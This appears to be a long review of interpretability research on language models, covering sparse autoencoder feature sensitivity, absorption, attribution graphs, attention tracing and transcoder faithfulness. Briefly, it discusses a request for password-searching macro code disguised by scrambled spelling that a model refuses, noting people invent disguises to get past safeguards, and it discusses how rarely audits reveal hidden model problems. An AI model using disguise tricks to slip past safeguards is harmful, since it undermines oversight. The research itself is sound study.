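A supernode can fill a gap only if someone has noticed it, and the usual way of inspecting features hides gaps. Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson addressed this problem in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. They defined specificity (usually called precision in machine learning) as the chance that a concept is present when the feature fires, and sensitivity (usually called recall) as the chance that the feature fires when the concept is present.

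Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 snippets of text are about neuroscience. A feature fires on 100 snippets, and 95 of those are about neuroscience. Then

specificity = 95 / 100 = 95%

sensitivity = 95 / 1,000 = 9.5%

Someone who checks the feature by reading the snippets that activate it will see 95 correct examples and five incorrect ones, but not the 905 examples it missed.

To measure sensitivity, researchers need text in which they know where the concept occurs. In 2023 the team had managed this only for concepts that a simple program can detect, such as DNA sequences. Turner, Jermyn and Batson instead used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens from 0 to 10 for relevance to each of four concepts, whose features *Scaling Monosemanticity* had showcased two months earlier. The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare to study. For the other three concepts, brain sciences, transit infrastructure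 and popular tourist attractions, the researchers took the snippets rated at least 9 and checked whether the feature was active anywhere in them.

Mostly, the showcased features were not active in snippets that Claude had rated as closely related to their concepts. For example, Claude gave a 10 to a passage about what stops nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue, but the brain sciences feature did not fire on any of its tokens. The showcased features were among the most sensitive 0.1% to 10% in the dictionary, but far from the top. The feature that responded to the most neuroscience snippets seemed to be about experimental methods in studies of people, and the researchers could not interpret the one that responded to the most transit snippets. Tourist attractions was the only concept with a feature that was active in every snippet rated 9 or higher, and the team had showcased a different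 feature for it.

The researchers then looked at which features were active where the showcased ones were not. Some seemed to cover the missed cases, such as one that fired very close to the word "brain". They concluded that a group of features may together represent a broad topic, so one feature's sensitivity is a poor guide to how well the whole SAE captures it. But if the SAE is faithful and interpretable, some combination of interpretable features should account for every clear instance of a concept, and they could not show that any combination did.

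The labels may explain part of the shortfall. One snippet the transit feature missed came from an online discussion about when to dig a tunnel with a boring machine and when to blast it. Claude rated the snippet 9 for transit infrastructure, but a feature for something narrower should not activate on it.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without using labels. They showed a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the feature. In a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B, most features did well. But of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The new texts were a fair test, because human raters judged 79% of a sample that had failed to activate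 their feature to be indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it.

About 6% of the interpretable features therefore missed at least half of their own kind of text, a much milder problem than the July 2024 study suggests. The difference is probably because the team's labels were broader than its features, although the two studies also used different models and SAEs. The true share may be higher than 6%. Tian and colleagues had to leave out 79% of the features they sampled from this SAE, because these fired too rarely or stopped firing when the text was shortened. This may bias their results toward simple features. They also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, across seven types of SAE.

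### Wrong labels in arithmetic

Arithmetic is a rare case in which researchers can check a feature's label exactly. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. The plots revealed numerous mistakes in the labels they had given features from ordinary text alone. For example, one feature detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, but they had labelled it "the sum ends in 5" because of the text that tended to follow where it was active.

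The wrong label, "sums ending in 5", would pass any check of specificity, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. But of the 10,000 sums, 1,000 end in 5, and only 200 of those 1,000 add such a pair, in either order. As a detector of sums ending in 5, the feature would have a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of at most 20%.

The mistake also changes the account of the mechanism, because a feature for "6 + 9" is an entry in a lookup table, a step toward the answer, while a feature for "ends in 5" is part of the answer. The researchers also had trouble distinguishing features that estimate the sum with different precision. They expected labels to be much worse for behaviors like refusals, where dozens of features may differ only in degree and no complete table of cases exists.

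### The contrastive and sort evaluations

The team had tried to quantify such problems in the August 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, where Jack Lindsey, Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly described two tests in which Claude predicts when a feature will fire. Both measure whether the examples people use to label features are enough to predict the features' behaviour.

The contrastive evaluation came out of researchers' frustration when looking for the feature for a concept. They would compare two prompts, one with the concept and one without, but often a feature fired on one prompt and not on another to which its label applied equally well. A "flower" feature might respond to a description of one kind of flower but not to another. In the test, Claude writes a sentence that involves a given concept, such as photosynthesis or a cake recipe, and a second sentence that is as similar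 as possible but leaves the concept out. For a feature that is active on only one of them, Claude then reads examples of text that activate the feature and guesses which sentence activated it.

The sort evaluation covers clusters of features that look alike but fire in different contexts. Claude reads the strongest examples for two features, then one further example, and guesses which of the two features that last example activates. Random guessing would be right half the time on either test.

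Templeton, Conerly and others then used the tests to compare six types of SAE, with about 260,000 features by default, on a medium-sized model. The newer designs did better than the ordinary SAE, but their results were too close to rank them against one another. They also reversed an earlier finding against a design that uses a tanh penalty.

Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly had many candidate scores and kept three that improved as the SAE's training loss fell, because their earlier experiments had convinced them that a lower loss means better features. Scores chosen this way are unlikely to reveal a problem that gets worse as the loss falls. The researchers did warn that their tests measure only one notion of interpretability.

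### Absorption

A month later, researchers outside Anthropic described a problem of this kind. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of concepts in which one implies the other. If a word is "short", for example, it starts with S. An SAE could fire both a "starts with S" feature and a "short" feature on this word. But it can activate one fewer feature by building "starts with S" into the "short" feature and leaving the general feature off. The general feature then seems to mean "starts with S" but doesn't fire on "short". Chanin and colleagues called this feature absorption.

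They proved that absorption lowers the loss. Let the general concept have direction g and the narrow one direction n, both of length 1 and at right angles, and let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. When both concepts are present, the general feature fires with strength 1 − δ along g, and the narrow feature fires with strength 1 along n + δg. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)g + (n + δg) = g + n

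which is exact for every δ. If both concepts are present with probability p and the general one is present alone with probability q, the average activity that the sparsity penalty charges for is

p(2 − δ) + q

This falls steadily as δ rises, so training favours full absorption. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.20, it falls from 0.30 to 0.25, and the reconstruction gets no worse.

The proof lets the narrow feature's direction grow longer without increasing the penalty, which many SAEs don't allow. If the penalty also increases with length, 2 − δ becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This still falls as δ rises, so the conclusion still holds.

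Chanin and colleagues found the "short" example in an SAE that Google DeepMind had trained on Gemma 2 2B. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a word's first letter from the model's activations. One SAE feature closely matched the probe for S and fired on most words starting with S. It didn't fire on "short", but a feature for that specific word did. The "short" feature pointed about a fifth as much in the probe's direction as the S feature, but fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Removing the "short" feature affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other feature. Once the researchers had taken out its "starts with S" component, removing the rest of the feature had no significant effect.

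To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the SAE features for the letter. They counted a case as absorption if a single other feature, pointing partly in the probe's direction, affected the answer much more than any other feature did. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, and they concluded that adjusting size or sparsity would not be enough to solve it.

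The count is probably too low, since it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed concept or the general feature fires weakly. But absorption may be unusually common in spelling, because every word has a first letter and common words often have their own features. The rate could be quite different for a concept like deception, where missed cases would matter more.

### Whether a right dictionary exists

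Bricken and colleagues had assumed that larger dictionaries come closer to an ideal set of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They called a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested completeness by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the feature duplicates information the smaller SAE already represented. Testing every combination would take too long, so the paper used the similarity between feature directions to predict which case applied. It mainly studied eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features. Of the 1,536 features in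 the second smallest, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". The smallest SAE was therefore incomplete, as were Claude 3 Sonnet's SAEs, which lacked features for some London boroughs.

The larger dictionaries also had features that each resembled several features of a smaller one. Sparsity can explain this. To describe objects with three possible colours and three possible shapes, an SAE can learn six features and use two per object, or learn nine combinations such as "blue square" and use one per object. The second option is sparser, even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

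To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose input is the feature directions of another SAE. It broke 49,152 features down into combinations of 2,304 shared parts, about four per feature. The parts of a feature for Albert Einstein were scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The last part is what we would expect if the Einstein feature had absorbed a general feature for such words.

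The parts explained only about 55% of the variance in the feature directions. In a second test, GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of a feature's parts and picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance, but the four wrong answers were random features, which made the task easier. The results are stronger evidence that many features are compounds than that these are the right components. They also come from two fairly small models, and from dictionaries far smaller than Anthropic's. Still, they undermine the 2023 picture, because a larger dictionary adds new combinations as well as finer detail. Leask and colleagues recommended choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

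### Matryoshka SAEs and meta-SAEs

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that many researchers had documented these problems. They illustrated absorption with a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles, and wrote that the field probably needs a hierarchical method in which general and specific features can coexist. They named Matryoshka SAEs and meta-SAEs as proposals that might help.

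A Matryoshka SAE, called after the Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries inside one another. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add up the reconstruction errors of all the nested dictionaries:

loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², for each nested size m

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features alone. The full loss also has a term, omitted here, that helps revive dead features. If "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" comes later, the smallest dictionary has to represent the first letter of "short" without the later feature. The loss therefore rises if "starts with S" fails to fire on "short". But the formula doesn't prevent absorption between two features that enter at the same level.

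They trained such SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 features in five nested sizes and compared them with six other designs. The table compares the results at an L0 of 40 with those of BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of tokens.

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

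The Matryoshka SAEs reduced absorption by about 90%, but they explained two percentage points less variance and took about 50% longer to train. They were also better at isolating single concepts. On almost all measures they stayed level or improved as the dictionary grew, while other designs often got worse. The tradeoff seems worthwhile for anyone who cares about what features mean.

These are the designers' own results, and the absorption test again uses first letters. Later papers add little independent evidence. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) repeats the favourable benchmark results but argues that nesting does not fully solve SAEs' problems, and proposes further training to make features less redundant and more stable. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) applies the design to systems that recommend products or media, but does not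 test it again on language models.

Meta-SAEs are a weaker repair. They work on a finished dictionary, so a feature that misses "short" still misses it. They can reveal that a narrow feature contains a general one, as in the Einstein example, so a researcher knows where to look for cases the general feature misses. Chanin and colleagues had hoped that an extension of meta-SAEs might reduce absorption, but Bussmann and colleagues got their large reduction by changing the training. Both proposals were for SAEs, and Anthropic's graphs use transcoders, so the results do not show whether a nested CLT would have a feature that fires on all twelve "during" prompts.

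## Prompts on which attribution graphs explained little

A graph can be made of well-behaved features and still omit the step a researcher wanted to understand. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The one-in-four estimate

The estimate of how often attribution graphs give satisfying insight is informal. Lindsey and colleagues say it is hard to quantify precisely, and they publish neither the list of prompts nor a rule for what counts as satisfying. They also chose the prompts themselves. If they favoured short prompts with one interesting answer, as the published cases suggest, graphs would probably do worse on unselected text. The completeness and replacement scores don't measure how often graphs give insight, because a person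 may learn little from a graph that scores well.

All the case studies come from the successful quarter of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues call them "undoubtedly a biased sample" shaped by the limits of their tools, and present them as existence proofs, or evidence that a mechanism operates in at least one context. They write that even in these cases, the findings cover only a small fraction of what the model does. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of their interventions, and tried to run those experiments only after settling on a case. These precautions make it less likely that they picked cases because the experiments went well, but provide no information about the prompts they left out.

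How much a success rate of one in four matters depends on the purpose. When the method works, according to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person can spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours. Someone looking for interesting mechanisms can afford to abandon three prompts for each one that works. Someone checking a model for hidden problems can't. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that a model has such a problem, and that the method would reveal it a quarter of the time. If a search finds nothing, the chance is still

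0.1 × 0.75 / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 7.7%

These numbers are only illustrative, but they fit the paper's view that finding no problems should reduce suspicion that a model is dangerous only very modestly.

The paper gives a second informal rate, for its case study of rhyming. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a second line that ends in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" are already active on the line break between the two lines, and changing them changes how the second line ends. The researchers found planned-word features like these in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the CLT may have lacked features for the planned words, or the model may not have planned at all. The graphs don't show which, so the rate doesn't measure how often the model plans.

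Lindsey and colleagues trace their failures to seven limitations that *Circuit Tracing* describes in detail. A graph explains little when the important step is the model's choice of where to attend, when the CLT has failed to reconstruct the relevant activity, or when the answer depends on a feature staying inactive. It can also be too complex to follow, or its features can be too narrow for the concept of interest. Even when a graph is readable, it is hard to generalise from one prompt to the whole model, and the CLT may not compute its outputs as the original model does.

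### What fixed attention patterns leave out

Each attention layer has several heads, and each head moves information from earlier positions to later ones. For a position q and a position k at or before it, the head computes a score:

score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W x_k

Here x_q and x_k are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions, and W is a matrix that the head has learned. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

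share(q, k) = exp(score(q, k)) / Σⱼ exp(score(q, j))

The head then sums share(q, k) · M x_k over all positions k and adds the result to position q. M is a second learned matrix that determines what the head copies. The team calls the part that sets the scores the QK circuit (for "query" and "key") and the part that copies information the OV circuit (for "output" and "value").

An attribution graph treats the amount of attention a head gives to each position as a constant. This keeps the effect of one feature on another linear, but the graph then shows what information the head moved and not why it attended to the position the information came from. Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which this omission matters little. They also found many prompts on which it made their graphs "essentially useless".

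The simplest example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Even very small transformers can do this with an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that came next. A head in an earlier layer first marks "Sally" as the word that followed "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the induction head attends to the marked position and copies the name.

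The graph for Haiku has arrows from "Sally" features on the name to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the output itself. This is accurate, but anyone could have guessed it from the prompt. The interesting part is the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which the graph doesn't show. Elhage and colleagues had explained induction heads in two-layer models in 2021, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that the new method might be a kind of regression here.

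The other example is a multiple-choice question that asks what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers B. In the graph, the answer comes from a feature active on the tokens after "(B)", a direct path from the letter, and features that promote saying "B". The graph doesn't show how the model picked out 1945 as the correct year.

The researchers knew that attention controlled the answer, because freezing the attention patterns kept the answer from changing. They then found three features that seem to mark the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and activating these on option C made the model answer C. They guessed that a head attends to the marked option and copies its letter. *Circuit Tracing* reports that they did not know whether one particular head was responsible, whether the marks entered the attention score directly, or whether another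 mechanism was working in parallel. This is a more serious failure than the one on the Aunt Sally prompt, where a researcher who knows about induction heads can fill in the missing step.

### The obfuscated malware request

Another prompt asks for an Office macro that searches for passwords, with most of the words disguised by scrambled letters and random capitals. Haiku refuses. The graph shows refusal-related features on the first tokens of its reply, and their causes should lie in the disguised words. But almost all the nodes on those words are error nodes, so a researcher can't tell from the graph whether the model refused because of the word "passwords" or because of the spelling itself.

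Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the prompt is very different from typical text and the CLT probably predicts the model's activity on it poorly. They suggest several remedies, including larger CLTs, further training on the kind of text a researcher wants to study, and a way of tracing causes back through error nodes even though nobody can label them. Further training on disguised requests might well fix this example, but it would help less with new disguises, which people trying to get past a model's safeguards have a reason to invent.

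### Features that matter because they are off

A feature with an activation of zero has no outgoing arrows, and the attribution graph leaves it out by default. But the model's answer sometimes depends on such a feature being off.

Lindsey and colleagues found that when someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku a question, "can't answer" features are on by default, and features for well-known people or known answers suppress them. A familiar name can trigger this suppression even when the model can't supply the fact in question. The researchers found some evidence that this was why the model made up an answer when asked to name a paper by a particular author.

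To explain an invented answer, a researcher needs to know what turned off the "can't answer" features. Suppose the default circuit contributes +2 to one of these features and a familiar name contributes −3. The total, −1, is below the threshold, so the feature stays off and the graph shows neither contribution.

Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph by hand, but they first have to suspect that it matters, and the CLT has tens of millions of candidates. In this case, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin" and looked at the features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. This worked, but someone has to think of the right comparison, and much of the appeal of attribution graphs was that they could reveal mechanisms nobody had guessed. Ameisen and colleagues also propose switching off active features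 to see which inactive ones become active.

### Graphs that are hard to summarise

On some prompts, the explanation may be in the graph but difficult to extract. *Circuit Tracing* reports that graphs typically contain hundreds of features and thousands of arrows, even for fairly short prompts and after pruning. Each feature receives many small inputs, so there is often no short explanation of why it activated. One feature can also affect another along several paths, some of which raise the second feature's activation while others lower it.

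Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with an example that shows how much a finished diagram simplifies. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The main path runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features makes the model answer "Sacramento". But the graph also has direct arrows from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut. Another feature activates when "Austin" is the likely next word and makes the model less likely to say it. The researchers see many features like this and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence, but aren't sure what they do or why they are so common.

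Lindsey and colleagues conclude that describing the model's mechanisms faithfully apparently takes an overwhelmingly large graph. If they are right, better dictionaries will not remove all the failures, because some come from the limit on how much a person can take in.

### Interference weights

An attribution graph covers one prompt, while a general map would show how features interact on every prompt. The CLT's weights seem to provide such a map, because the direct connection between two features is the same whatever the prompt. The connections made sense for arithmetic, where features for saying a number that ends in 5 receive input from "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features. Elsewhere, Ameisen and colleagues found most connections hard to understand. One feature clearly promotes saying "15", but the tokens it promotes most strongly also include "duty", "gag" and "temper".

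The team attributes such connections to superposition and calls them interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study them in a small network that has to pass many features through a few dimensions:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x holds the features, W compresses them into the smaller space, Wᵀ maps them back, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The network should return each feature unchanged, so ideally WᵀW would connect each feature only to itself. But the connection between two features is the overlap (the dot product) of their directions, and 100 features can't all be at right angles to each other in 20 dimensions.

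If two unrelated features have an overlap of 0.2, an input of 1 on one adds 0.2 to the output for the other. A bias of −0.2 on that output cancels the effect. The false connection remains in the weights but does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

Olah and colleagues trained two such networks from different random starting points. The useful connections were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated version, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so a researcher couldn't remove the interference by ignoring small weights. A more principled test is to remove each connection and measure the change in the network's loss, but this would take far too much computation for a large model, since the 30 million features of the largest Haiku CLT form about 450 trillion pairs.

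Olah and colleagues, who ask readers to treat all the note's claims with low confidence, also write that the team studied attribution graphs primarily to avoid interference weights. Most of these false connections drop out on a single prompt, because they involve features that are inactive or outputs that are implausible there. Restricting the analysis to one prompt therefore works around a problem that the team had not solved. Olah and colleagues think this problem may be the main obstacle to a general account of a model's circuits.

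If one feature always suppresses another, the two never fire together. Discarding connections between features that never fire together, as a shortcut, would therefore remove connections such as the ones that turn off the "can't answer" features.

Turner and colleagues later identified interference weights in a trained one-layer language model. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection can only make the predictions worse. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by just 0.01 nats, or about a 1% drop in the probability of the correct token. Removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats.

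Writing out every connection separately had expanded the model from 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million weights, so the remaining 30% would still be about 99 million, over thirty times as many as the original model has. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better set of features would give a sparser map.

### Explaining where the model attends

A few weeks after the team published its graphs, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues described in *Progress on Attention* (April 2025) several approaches to attention they had tried since the previous year. They had trained a wide attention layer to imitate the original one with simpler heads, but ran into training difficulties they couldn't resolve.

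The researchers had more success with the multitoken transcoder, which extracts features at one position and carries them to other positions using a learned mix of the existing heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. They took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition, the idea that a model spreads one attention behaviour across several heads, much as it spreads concepts across neurons.

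The multitoken transcoder reuses the original model's attention patterns, so it can't explain them. To explain them, Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn matched pairs of features, one for the position that attends and one for the position that receives attention. The simplest version had trouble reproducing the original patterns with a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of its performance, however many others the researchers added. They wrote that the biggest remaining question was how to understand why models attend where they do.

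In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, took a more direct route. They used SAEs to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features and then multiplied out the attention score:

score(q, k) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ and vᵢ are the activation and direction of feature i at position q, and aⱼ and vⱼ are those of feature j at position k. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, so sorting the terms by size shows which pairs made the head attend there. The researchers call these contributions QK attributions. They also compute head loadings, which measure how much each head contributed to a given arrow in the graph.

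Head loadings required a different kind of graph. Information can pass between transcoder features many layers apart through any sequence of heads, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore used SAE features at every layer, so that each arrow crosses only one attention layer. But this makes the arrows through MLP layers nonlinear, whereas they were linear with transcoders. Explanations of those steps may be uninterpretable, or hold only for the prompt being studied.

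The new method explained the Aunt Sally prompt. On the first "Sally", features for first names interact with features for a title that precedes a name, and attention heads copy over the information that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the important heads combine two rules, attending to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features in the attention scores of about 3% to 10% of the model's heads, and Haiku stopped copying "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. They had to change so many heads probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, changing less than half as many was enough.

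The method explained only part of the model's answer to the World War II prompt. The heads that carry the letter B always tend to attend to "correct answer" features, and more strongly when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. When the researchers suppressed these features on option B and added them to A or C, the answer changed accordingly, which largely confirms their guess from March. But they could not fully explain how the "correct answer" features become active on 1945, because error nodes hide the inputs from the words of the question. The graph now shows how the model picks the marked option, but it still doesn't show in any detail how the model knows when the war ended.

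A third example shows why guesses about attention need testing. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers expected the model to work out the banana's color and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, some attention heads attend from the color to "banana" when the color matches the fruit, and others do so when it doesn't. By replacing "yellow" with "red" in the inputs to these heads, the researchers could change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

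QK attributions explain the score at each position, but how much attention a head gives a position also depends on the scores at the other positions. If one position has a score of 2 and the only other has a score of 0, the first gets 88% of the attention. If the second score rises to 2, the first position's share falls to 50%, even though its own score hasn't changed. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that mattered. They also ignored the effect of word order, which would matter if the text mentioned several aunts.

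Their examples do not include the obfuscated malware request, whose graph failed mainly for reasons other than attention. They describe their case studies as first attempts and give no new estimate of how often graphs succeed, so it is unclear how far the repair raised the earlier estimate of one quarter. They encourage others to add attention to the public graph tools.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (May 2026) returned to the multiple-choice case with an interactive tool for studying what a head does across a wide range of text. The texts on which the answer-selection head was most active included no multiple-choice questions. In a dialogue and a sentiment-labelling task, the head relied on different features but seemed to do something similar, attending to content that the model had marked as relevant and copying it. The 2025 explanation was therefore right about the prompt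 but too narrow to describe the head in general. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one general function, but they had checked only a handful of examples and had no description precise enough to test.

Feature pairs can also miss a condition on when a head attends. Haiku reads a year such as 1776 as two tokens, "1" and "776", and one head attends from the second to the first. The feature pairs were consistent with the head doing this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

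Luger and colleagues write that they still don't know how to do for an attention layer what a transcoder does for an MLP layer. Researchers understand few attention heads well enough to know what the right units would look like. One head can have several unrelated functions, several heads may share a function, and a single function may involve more dimensions than a person can easily interpret. Goodfire also notes in *interpreting lm parameters* that it has been hard to decompose attention and MLP layers with the same activation-based methods, and proposes decomposing a model's weights instead.

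In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn and colleagues reported significant evidence for attention superposition. A year later, in *HeadVis*, Luger and colleagues suspected that it occurs but had no confirmed example in a real language model. The two statements are compatible, because a transcoder that works better with several heads per feature suggests that heads share functions but doesn't identify which ones.

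## Whether the replacement model computes as the original does

A transcoder could predict an MLP layer's output accurately without computing it the way the layer does, so accurate reconstruction is weak evidence of mechanistic faithfulness. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder with zero training error could have learned a fundamentally different function, and so could make large errors on unfamiliar inputs. Even on the training text, where its graphs would have no error nodes, they might show steps that the original model doesn't take.

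Two programs can return the same sorted list even if one repeatedly swaps neighbours and the other sorts each half and then merges them. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses this comparison but adds that transcoders have less freedom than sorting programs, because they have to match the original model layer by layer. Two sorting programs that had to hold the same values in memory after every step would probably be the same program. The team also trained its CLTs on a broad range of text, which should rule out some false mechanisms.

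Neither safeguard ensures that the features are correct. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a test on a model whose true components the researchers knew in advance. The transcoder's reconstruction error was only 1%, but the directions its features wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, or an angle of about 45 degrees. An SAE did worse, with an error of 3.8% and a similarity of 0.465.

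### The perturbation experiments of 2025

If two models compute using the same steps, disturbing one of those steps should affect both models in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues used this idea to test their graphs and the local replacement model behind them.

The researchers tested the graphs using influence scores, which add up one feature's effect on another over paths of any length. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph and measured how much the features downstream changed in the original model. The Spearman correlation between influence and effect, which compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical, was 0.72. Few pairs of features combined a large influence score with no effect, or a low score with a large effect. But both measures ignore sign, so this test would miss a graph that shows one feature exciting another when it actually inhibits it.

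The local replacement model matches the original exactly on an undisturbed prompt. The researchers therefore made the same change to both models, with attention patterns fixed, and compared how the change spread through later layers. One layer on, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If two effects have the same size and a cosine similarity of c, the error is

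2 − 2c = 2 − 1.6 = 0.4

We would expect these figures if the replacement model gets the size of the effect about right at first but its direction wrong by about 37 degrees.

The errors then compound over further layers, with the direction getting gradually worse and the size sometimes becoming wildly wrong. The researchers suspect this happens because the local replacement model holds the normalisation factors fixed. In the original model, normalisation rescales the residual stream after a disturbance, which limits how far the effect can grow.

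The largest dictionaries were slightly less faithful than smaller ones in the direction of their effects, and had larger errors in magnitude. But larger dictionaries did better on reconstruction and interpretability, so someone who judged CLTs by those scores would choose a size at which faithfulness had begun to decline.

PLTs matched the direction of changes in the original model about as well as CLTs did. Their error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest PLTs it accumulated slightly faster over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues think the CLT may have an advantage over longer distances because its features write directly to later layers. They conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level but leave substantial room for improvement. In a graph, a link between neighbouring layers is more reliable than a chain that runs through most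 of the model.

### What steering experiments test

The case studies rely mainly on steering, which means boosting or suppressing supernodes in the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues for this check. An attribution graph directly explains the replacement model, but the researchers measure an intervention's effect in the original. In the example about the capital of Texas, the original model switched its answer to "Sacramento". If the replacement model misrepresented the computation, it would tend to predict effects that don't appear in the original.

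The steering method makes this independence smaller than it seems. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so adding its output again at each layer could count the same effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate the altered MLP outputs once, hold them fixed up to a chosen layer, and let the original model run normally from there.

Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a word. With the attention patterns fixed, A's direct effect on B is a sum of fixed weights, and the researchers calculated the arrow from A to B the same way. They write that steering is "nearly forced" to confirm such direct effects. It is certain to confirm them if the altered outputs run up to the layer where B reads its input. Only the later effects on C and the word can show that the graph is wrong.

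In an experiment on the sum 36 + 59, the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6. This weakened the later "6 + 9" and "sum ends in 5" features but left the features that estimate the size of the sum mostly intact. Claude 3.5 Haiku then answered 98, as if it had added 9 + 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The experiment supports the claim that the model computes the last digit and the size through separate pathways, but it doesn't show precisely how either one works.

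Steering also often requires exaggerated strengths. Setting a feature to zero may hardly change the output, so the team usually sets it to a negative multiple of its original activation. In the graph for "National Digital Analytics Group", reversing the feature that promotes A as the second letter of the acronym had only a minor effect on the answer, and a clear effect required five times that strength. To switch on an inactive feature, the team often uses activations well above the feature's usual range.

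Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so they have to intervene more strongly to make up for what is missing. This is plausible, since the supernode for the letter A contained a single feature while the one for D contained six. But an unusually strong intervention may also put the model in a state it never reaches on its own, which would make the result weaker evidence of how the model normally works.

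The researchers typically steer whole groups of features and report the layer range with the largest effect. They call this validation very coarse. Ideally, a graph would predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature.

### A false mechanism in Olah's toy model

Olah wrote in August 2025 that he had underappreciated how radical a change the 2024 move to transcoders was. The team had moved from modelling what a network represents to modelling how it computes. An SAE only has to describe the activations, so its description is valid if its features are interpretable and add up to the activations, even if it isn't the most useful description. A transcoder is also meant to model how the network produces its output, so it can be wrong even when its features are interpretable and its error is low.

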